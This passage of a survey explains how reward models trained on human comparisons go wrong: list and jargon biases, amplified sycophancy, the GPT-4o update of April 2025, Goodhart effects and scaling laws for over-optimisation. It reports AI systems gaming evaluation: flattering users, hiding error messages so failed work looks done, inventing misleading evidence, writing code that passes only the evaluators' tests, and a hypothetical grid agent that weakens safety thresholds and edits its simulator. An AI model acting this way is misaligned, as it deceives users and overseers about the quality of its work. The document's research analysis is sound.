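Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the training comparisons. When only one of the two answers used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it only 54.4% of the time. Yet the reward models' preferences differed from people's on about 13% of the list pairs and more than half of the jargon pairs.

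The preferences for lists and for jargon look like two different errors. People did like lists, and the reward models copied that preference fairly accurately, so it is a mistake only if the raters were wrong to like them. The reward models also learned to favour jargon, which people did not favour when nothing else differed. In ordinary comparisons, technical words probably tend to appear in answers by better-informed models, so the reward models learned to give the words themselves higher scores. More varied comparisons could fix the jargon problem, but more comparisons of the same kind would not reduce a reward model's preference for lists.

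To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the models further on these pairs, mixed with some ordinary ones. The average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Most of the gain came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points respectively. Disagreement fell by only 3.4 points for length, and it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user.

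With so few questions per feature, the smaller changes may be chance, but the two increases probably occurred because the new pairs always put the feature in the losing answer. This teaches the reward model that the feature is bad, when a developer would usually want it not to matter. Adding the feature to winning answers equally often would avoid this, but the reward model might then ignore lists even when a reader needs one. The developer therefore still has to decide which of the raters' tastes to keep.

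### How a mild taste for agreement grows

Older evidence suggests that raters reward sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues labelled the features of answers in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive, although truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

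*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports a milder effect in three preference datasets. Its grader accounts for whether the user's claim is valid, because agreeing with someone who is right is not a fault. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the effect differed between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Human comparisons therefore don't teach flattery in all cases, but they can still teach it for some topics and kinds of claim.

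Even a mild bias can have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out from the formula for the optimal policy. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let p be the share of the starting policy's answers that agree with the user, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(r/β) over the agreeing and the correcting answers. The optimal policy changes the share of agreeing answers by

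p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

Suppose the starting policy agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 62% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model translates this preference into a reward gap of about 0.5. The optimal policy then agrees 29% of the time when the KL penalty coefficient β is 1, 65% when it is 0.25 and 97% when it is 0.1, even though the raters' preference is the same in all three cases. If the starting policy assigns high probability to the correct facts and almost never agrees with the false belief, training has almost no agreement to amplify.

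When training pressure is weak and the Bradley-Terry model fits, whether training shifts a model towards agreeing or correcting depends on the average log-odds of raters' choices between the two, not on which kind of answer usually wins. If raters prefer agreement 55% of the time on nine pairs out of ten, but prefer correction 95% of the time on the tenth, the average favours correction, because a few errors that almost everyone rejects can outweigh many mild preferences for a pleasant answer.

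Shapira and colleagues also measured how public reward models score sycophantic answers. They added a user's wrong guess to factual questions, then sampled 64 answers that agreed with the guess and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, an uncomfortably large minority, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. Best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on these prompts and less common on the rest, where the reward models favoured correction.

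Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that would stop agreement from increasing, which is to subtract β log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the example above, this comes to 0.5, equal to the raters' bias. They did not train a policy with the correction. Doing so would require a detector to identify false beliefs and the answers that endorse them, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to get around it. Replacing the raters with a general-purpose language model may not help either. The three commercial models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred the more sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

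### Mistakes that raters cannot see

A careful rater who isn't swayed by flattery can still reward a bad answer if they can't see its faults. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI agent that installs software while the rater sees only a log of its work. The agent can add a short instruction to its command that discards error messages. If the installation then fails, the log is empty, as it would be if the agent had never tried.

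Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 3 to the user, a failure with a visible error −2, and a failure with a hidden error −3, because it is harder to repair. Not trying is worth 0. A rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it did not try, and so values the empty log at −0.6.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as the rater sees it |
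|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and discards errors | 0 | 1.2 |
| Does not try | 0 | −0.6 |

A reward model trained on this rater's comparisons learns that discarding errors is the best choice. The rater's reasoning is valid, but they aren't suspicious enough of the agent. If they thought an empty log meant a hidden failure more than two thirds of the time, discarding errors would no longer help the agent. But raters would have to become more suspicious as the policy changed, and a fixed set of comparisons reflects only how suspicious they were when they made them.

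Raters who are too suspicious cause a different problem. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, a successful installation normally prints no message, so a sceptical rater assumes the agent skipped the installation. The agent learns to prove that it did the work by printing a detailed log that the user would rather not have.

Lang and colleagues prove that these two problems cover all the cases in their setting. They assume that what the rater sees depends only on what happened, and that there are unlimited comparisons. For any policy,

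apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

If the policy that looks best to raters has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the best policy, raters must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first deceptive inflation and the second, when it lowers true value, overjustification. The same argument applies to DPO.

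One remedy is to build the rater's beliefs into the reward model. In the example, a learning algorithm given the 20% figure could allow for it. In simulations of four small cases where ordinary RLHF failed, this method found the best policy in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. But some comparisons don't contain the necessary information. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent would have discarded its errors, so the rater's choices can't show how much they would mind, however many are collected. In practice, developers would also have to estimate what each rater believes. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap judgements with a few expensive ones in which the rater sees everything, or letting raters question the policy about its work.

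### Do people approve more wrong answers after training?

Wen and colleagues tested this concern with human evaluators on two tasks, using policies with 7 billion parameters. In the reading task, a model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the programming task, students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy against a reward model fitted to judgements of similar arguments and another against a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, to imitate how the students checked them, and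 used no learned reward model.

| Task and reward | Increase in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The proportion of correct answers barely changed. The last two columns cover only questions that both the original and the trained policy got wrong, so the increase does not come from a different mix of questions. The evaluators were not less careful either, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's work. The trained reading policies invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong options. The trained programming policy wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' tests but failed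 more thorough ones.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later tried to build on this work and found serious problems with the reading task. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward models received the question, the options and the argument, but not the passage. The policy's input was cut off after about 482 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that about 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. When they repeated the training with the original settings, the policy gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time. The policy could hardly have learned to answer correctly under these conditions, so it could only learn to sound correct.

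They then gave both the policy and the Chatbot Arena reward model the whole passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original study had found no improvement. When they kept the newer model but cut the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains most of the difference in accuracy. But even with the text cut, they did not see the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell, so that pattern also depended on the older model or the way it answered.

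*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that many developers with less computing power also cut long texts, and that their own team withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. The second point is reasonable, since the reward model stands in for such people. But a rater's lack of time doesn't justify hiding the passage from the policy, and a developer who wanted correct answers would not hide it.

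Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they retrained only one of the three policies. About 30% to 35% of the programming prompts were also cut short, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. Even so, people approved many more wrong answers from the trained policies. The experiment shows that a policy can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate when its reward comes from a judge that can't check the work. It provides little evidence about how often this happens when both the policy and the judge have the information they need.

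To help raters check more, researchers have used language models to break a task into smaller parts, write test cases, criticise an answer or debate both sides of a question. Wen and colleagues point out that most of these studies did not test their methods on the subtle, misleading errors that matter here.

### Raters who want different things

Raters would still sometimes disagree even if they saw everything and judged perfectly. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or what instructions they had. They imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families.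 Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which is slightly more convenient for most users but very harmful to the few who need it.

Suppose 60% of raters gain 1 from answer A and nothing from answer B, while 40% gain 10 from B and nothing from A. The average benefit is 0.6 for A and 4 for B. But A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the fitted model scores it log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, above B. Unlimited data would give the same result, because each comparison records which answer a rater prefers but not how strongly.

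A better algorithm could not recover the average benefit from these choices either, because the same choices are compatible with opposite rankings. If the minority gained only 1 from B instead of 10, every rater would choose as before, but A would have the higher average, at 0.6 against 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that every method that learns only from comparisons fails in some cases of this kind.

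They also show that if all possible pairs of answers are compared equally often, the usual method ranks answers by their average win rate against the others. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, and it means that adding a new answer can change the order of the existing ones. If 60% of people prefer A to B, A ranks first. Now suppose the dataset also includes C, which everyone considers slightly worse than B. The 60% rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but B wins 40% of the time against A and every time against C, an average of 70%. B therefore moves into first place, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

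The rule can also reward dishonesty. If the majority falsely said they preferred C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would be back in first place. Hired raters have little reason to do this, but organised users who rate a public chatbot might.

If the differences between raters resemble random noise, independent between answers and with the same distribution for each, the fitted ranking still matches the average benefit under mild conditions. It can fail to match when a particular group consistently wants a particular kind of answer. The average may also not be the right goal, because it gives the most weight to whoever feels most strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous.

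Their own proposal is for the reward model to predict a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, the network gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. A large σ is meant to show that people value the answer differently, not that the model has seen too little data. A second version, called categorical, instead gives a probability to each of several fixed reward levels.

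They tested both on a dataset from Anthropic in which raters had judged half the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and half by which was less harmful. The reward model's input did not include the criterion a rater had used. To see what the model had learned, they scored pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help.

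| Reward model | Comparisons used | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical, average reward | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious reward | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is close to the bottom of an answer's predicted range, so an answer that is very helpful by one standard and very harmful by the other scores badly. Using this score cut the share of harmful choices roughly in half compared with the ordinary model and lowered helpfulness by 2 points. Using the average of the range did worse than the ordinary model, so predicting a range was not enough by itself. The version that predicts a mean and standard deviation showed the same pattern, making harmful choices 30.5% of the time with the average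 and 20.3% with the cautious score.

The method helps find disagreement, but it doesn't determine how to handle it. Caution makes sense for harmful requests, where one serious objection should probably be decisive, but it would not help the students who need the grant. In the example with answers A and B, some raters gain nothing from either answer, so both ranges have the same lowest value. The experiment tested only how the reward models scored fixed answers, not what a policy trained on those scores would do.

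A simpler remedy is to record the context. Anthropic's data had separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, so a developer could train two reward models and decide openly how to combine them. A developer can also account for differences between groups of raters if it knows who they are, and between individual users if they explain in the prompt what they want. But no one can record every relevant difference, and raters may interpret the same instructions differently without realising it.

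### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even when raters see the whole answer and agree about it, their ratings sometimes don't measure what the developer needs to know. OpenAI had this problem with an update to GPT-4o that it rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI later wrote that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

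The update had added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users may also press thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. Results on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but nobody had asked them to look specifically for sycophancy, and none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured it. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the favourable results despite the testers' doubts, and later called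 this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Besides adding the thumbs-up signal, the update changed how the model used memory and more recent data, among other things. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have caused the sycophancy. In some cases, the model's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence that this happened broadly. It has not published a test that removes one change at a time, so we don't know how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

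The incident shows why the A/B tests were poor protection against this kind of error. They relied on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the product. If people like being flattered, a model trained on their approval will also do well in a test of their approval. The expert testers were useful because they judged by a different standard.

Users' ratings may also be more prone to this bias than those of hired raters. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training is more likely to produce sycophancy when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, because someone with a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that shares it. They did not test the idea, but it suggests an easy change in which a different person judges the answers. Chandna and colleagues similarly distinguish users from paid raters. They doubt that Wen and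 colleagues' experiment shows much about ordinary training on paid raters' judgements, but accept that optimising users' feedback has led to misleading behaviour in real products.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the numbers look good. Asking users for feedback later should catch advice that turns out badly, but it may not catch flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which people preferred sycophantic advice about their relationships with others, and trusted it more.

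## What happens when a model is optimised hard against the score

Training favours answers with high scores, and an answer can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The errors described so far therefore do more damage than they would if developers picked answers at random. Harder training favours both good and overrated answers more strongly.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

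Best-of-n sampling is the simplest case. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus the reward model's error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If we draw 16 answers and keep the one with the highest score, that score averages 2.50. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half, and the chosen answer's true quality averages only 1.25. The error averages zero across all answers, but it averages 1.25 in the chosen ones because selecting for high scores also favours answers that the reward model overrates.

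*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the general rule. With the same assumptions but any spread of errors, the expected quality of an answer with score s is

s × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the errors had twice the standard deviation of quality, only a fifth of a high score would be real.

This effect is called regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of intelligent agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best. The paper calls this the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to beat, because shrinking high scores towards the average corrects for it. The correction makes the forecast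 more accurate, but if all the scores are equally noisy, it doesn't change which answer ranks first.

Under regressional Goodhart, selection improves true quality by less than the scores indicate, but true quality keeps rising with n. It falls only if something else goes wrong. In the last column of this table, one answer in 1,000 is defective, with a true quality of −1, but the reward model mistakenly scores it 10.

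| Answers drawn (n) | Winner's score, noise only | Winner's true quality, noise only | Winner's true quality, noise and rare defective answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.21 |

With 16 answers, the defect lowers the result by 0.04 on average, which a test would hardly detect. With 1,000 answers, at least one defective answer appears 63% of the time and is almost always selected, so the result is worse than with four answers. This is extremal Goodhart, in which a relationship between score and quality that holds for ordinary answers breaks down for extreme ones. Another example is the straight-line reward model from the section on unfamiliar text, which kept rewarding detail that no longer helped readers. *Embedded Agency* points out that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour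 changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

There are two further kinds. In causal Goodhart, the score depends on something that accompanies quality without producing it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but making an answer longer doesn't make it informative. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton thought the models in their experiments were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

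### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurement of over-optimisation. They used a gold model, a 6-billion-parameter reward model originally built for InstructGPT, to score 100,000 pairs of answers, and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

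The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that these curves fit the gold score's gain:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly quality improves at first and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it back down. (This β is not the coefficient of the KL penalty.) For best-of-n, no estimate of the divergence is necessary, because it follows from n:

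KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n gain is d − 0.2d². It peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 answers. Most of the gain comes much earlier, reaching 0.99 at 16 answers and 1.18 at 100. The curve returns to zero at d = 5, or 25 nats, which would take nearly 200 billion answers. For these values, ordinary best-of-n sampling would waste computation long before it did serious harm.

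Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small d.

Coefficients fitted for one method don't apply to the other. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1, so α = 1 and β = 0.2 would put the peak at almost 3,000 nats. Reinforcement learning also uses much more KL divergence to achieve the same improvement. Each update starts from the previous update's policy, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence may be unrelated to the reward. A developer therefore can infer very little about a safe KL limit for reinforcement learning from a safe limit for best-of-n.

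Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat guessing. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training for four passes over the same comparisons was no better than training for one. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at nearly the same divergence.

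Developers use the KL penalty partly to prevent over-optimisation, but adding it raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably raising the gold score. The policy followed the same gold-score curve and stopped sooner, much as if the researchers had ended training early. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings, and they ran their other reinforcement-learning experiments without the penalty.

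Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, since noise alone would not cause one under their assumptions. They also calculate what would happen if developers trained a new reward model on fresh comparisons along the way. Splitting a total distance d into k equal stages gives

d(α − β log d + β log k)

provided that α and β stay the same and the distances add up. The benefit grows only with the logarithm of k, so going from one stage to two helps as much as going from ten to twenty.

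The gold model stands in for the raters, so the experiment leaves out the error that arises when raters' choices differ from what developers want. A policy's gold score could rise even as the policy becomes more sycophantic. The gold and proxy models also share the GPT-3 architecture, and may share some mistakes that people would not make. For both reasons, true quality may peak earlier than the gold score does.

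### What more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves change with the amount of data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the attainable gain in true quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The amount of data and how far the policy can move each set a limit, and the lower limit applies. Raising the other one doesn't help.

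The proof treats the rewards of answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and it derives each of the two limits separately. For the KL budget, it starts from a policy chosen independently of the rewards, so the expected gain is zero. Moving K nats away from that policy can make better answers more likely, but very good answers are so rare that favouring them uses a lot of the budget. For any positive number t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. Minimising this over t gives a limit of σ√(2K).

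The part about data is a counting argument. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one outside this set gives average quality. If a given answer suits the prompt with probability p, the policy can do no better than pick the best of about 2pM relevant answers, which is expected to beat the average by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

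Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get close to these limits. If the comparisons cover every pair among about √(2M) answers, they give the full ranking of those answers, and the policy can choose from the top. For large M and K, the guaranteed gain is within a factor of about 1.4 of the upper limit. They advise letting the KL budget grow in line with log(pM).

This implies that the attainable gain grows slowly with more data. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons doubles log M, so the gain rises by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. That factor depends on p. If only 1% of the compared answers are relevant to a typical prompt, the same increase in data quadruples log(pM) and doubles the gain.

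The formula levels off but never falls, because it describes the best policy that the data allow. In the proof, the proxy is the exact average of the true reward given the comparisons, so optimising it harder doesn't reduce expected quality. That isn't guaranteed when the proxy is a trained network. The formula therefore explains how much there is to gain, but it is little help in estimating how badly an ordinary reward model fails once a policy is over-optimised against it.

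Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used them to choose among n answers to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score at any n. They also reweighted the same answers by the exponential of their scores, which approximates the optimal policy under a KL penalty.

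With the smallest proxy and best-of-n, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M, so returns diminish fast. But log M explained 99.0%, and it did slightly better than √(log M) when the researchers added noise to the gold model's judgements. The advantage of √(log M) over log M was clearer with the larger proxies and noiseless labels.

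√(log M) and log M are hard to tell apart in this experiment because √(log M) rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6, and over that range it is almost linear in log M. The choice matters more for extrapolation, since a gain proportional to log M would double between 1,000 and 1,000,000 comparisons. Every fitted curve also included a free constant, so the good fit supports the shape of the law but not the factor of 1.4. The dataset grew by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts more than from the number of comparisons.

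Aouad and colleagues did not use human raters or train a policy, and they leave both to future work. Because reinforcement learning and best-of-n behaved so differently in the earlier experiments, the KL half of the rule is not yet safe to use as a setting for a training run.

### When a KL limit fails

The σ√(2K) limit depends on extreme rewards being extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when they are more common, as in a heavy-tailed distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x as x grows. Wealth and stock-market returns are common examples, while the bell curve is light-tailed.

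Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds x is 1/x³ for large x. A policy could behave like the reference policy except that once in 100,000 answers it writes one with an error above a million. Its average score would rise by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. If scores were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the same rise would require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats. Average true quality would hardly change, because the other 99,999 answers would be the same as before.

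Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, there are policies with an average score as high as we like and a KL divergence from the reference policy as close to zero as we like. When error in the reward model causes the heavy tail, such a policy may be no better than the reference policy, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem doesn't show that reinforcement learning would find such a policy, and an answer that the policy writes once in many millions of attempts may never appear in training.

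*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about simply selecting answers by score. Bell-shaped errors produce only a weak Goodhart effect. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than true quality, higher scores go with lower quality among the top-scoring answers. Noise alone can therefore cause a decline in quality if its extremes are large enough.

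Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores on text from a Llama chat model looked close to a bell curve. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores, but the best one was far too improbable to be useful. Writing it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by about 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

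This is reassuring about tails, but it doesn't explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, since light-tailed, independent errors should not cause that. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the errors are not independent of quality. The features that lead a reward model to overrate an answer may also make the answer worse.

An example shows how much it matters that a reward model's errors are independent of quality. Suppose quality is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, but its scores for answers within one standard deviation of the average have an error with a standard deviation of 2. Neither quality nor error has heavy tails, and the errors average zero at every level of quality. Even so, the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre answers, because a large error on a mediocre answer is far more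 common than an exceptional answer, and selecting harder doesn't help. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain how well RLHF has worked.

### The same pattern under DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, but it can still over-optimise. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this on Reddit summaries in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions on the same comparisons. They tried seven strengths of the KL constraint for each model size and method, and used GPT-4 to judge the resulting summaries against those in the dataset.

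Quality again rose and then fell as the policies moved further from their starting point. With loose constraints, the models often peaked after seeing only a quarter of the comparisons and got worse for the rest of a single pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once. IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of an ever-larger one, was less prone to this decline, and the largest model trained with it showed little or none.

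Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape of their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the data support a rise and fall in win rate more strongly than they support any particular equation.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the comparisons, which very different policies can fit equally well. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. One rater prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has compared the third with anything. DPO's loss is lowest when the first two have kept their relative probabilities. A policy that splits its answers evenly between them achieves this, but so does one that almost always gives the third answer. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so a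 policy can fit them in many ways while moving probability to text that no rater has seen. In a small artificial problem with a single comparison, all three methods moved probability to unseen sequences.

For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy with which the policy's implicit reward predicted preferences was closely related to summary quality, so these ordinary warning signs were of little help. Correcting for length, a known weakness of DPO, changed the curve but did not remove the decline. GPT-4 was the only judge, so the win rates also reflect its biases. Still, the results make it unlikely that over-optimisation comes only from querying a separate reward model on unfamiliar answers.

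### From worse answers to catastrophe

So far, optimising too hard against the score has led to bad summaries and wasted training. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that the same over-optimisation becomes disastrous when a very capable agent acts in the world and its reward depends only on outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues compare two robots. The first is controlled by an untrained network, so it falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is superintelligent and pursues an arbitrary goal, such as maximising the output of a random network that takes camera images as input, and it might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They argue that most conceivable outcomes are much worse for people than the present, but that reaching them takes skill. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls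 below a threshold set between the values of these two outcomes.

Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about people's preferences that a proxy must contain to keep a fully capable agent above the threshold:

information ≥ (1 / a) × D

Here a is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D is a KL divergence that grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The first factor is needed because any single safe outcome a designer describes may turn out to be impossible, so the proxy has to recognise enough safe outcomes that at least one is possible.

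If the threshold is 0.5 on a scale where pursuing an arbitrary goal gives about 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If any particular outcome is attainable only one time in a billion, the proxy then needs at least 4 billion bits. A comparison supplies at most one bit, so comparisons alone would have to number at least 4 billion, whereas InstructGPT used 33,000 ranked prompts. Marklund and colleagues have far larger numbers in mind, since describing one outcome of a long coding project might take terabytes.

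A hypothetical agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid illustrates the danger of optimising hard against a score. The agent is rewarded for keeping outages low and for writing code that passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer who thought of this trick could forbid it, but there are arguably too many such tricks to list.

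The theorem's weakest assumption is that an agent can't learn anything about the value of one outcome from the value of another. Reward models are useful because they generalise, as the evidence on transfer between datasets and languages shows. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes with identical values, and argue that the required information may stay just as large, but this version still assumes that different groups are independent. Pretraining on human writing also gives a model far more information about what people value than the comparisons do, and information from any source counts towards the theorem's requirement. So the theorem shows that a safe goal needs a lot of information, but it doesn't show that real systems lack it.

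They write that their results cover any objective that current industrial methods produce. This claim seems too broad for a reward model that scores a chatbot's answer directly, without data on its consequences. The claim is more plausible for agents that work for days and are rewarded for the final result.

Aouad and colleagues use a similar mathematical model but get a much milder result because they make a different assumption about choices the data don't cover. They assume that an unknown answer is on average as good as the starting policy's answers, while Marklund and colleagues assume that an unknown outcome is on average far worse than the present. The first assumption seems reasonable for best-of-n sampling from a decent assistant, and the second for a powerful agent that searches widely for unusual strategies. Reinforcement learning on language models lies somewhere in between.

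Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. However little information the designer can supply, some proxy and some limited amount of optimisation will improve on the starting point, as long as the equally good starting policies differ in how well they would really do. A KL penalty limits the optimisation, as in RLHF, but the theorem doesn't give the right amount.

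### Why training often survives a bad grader

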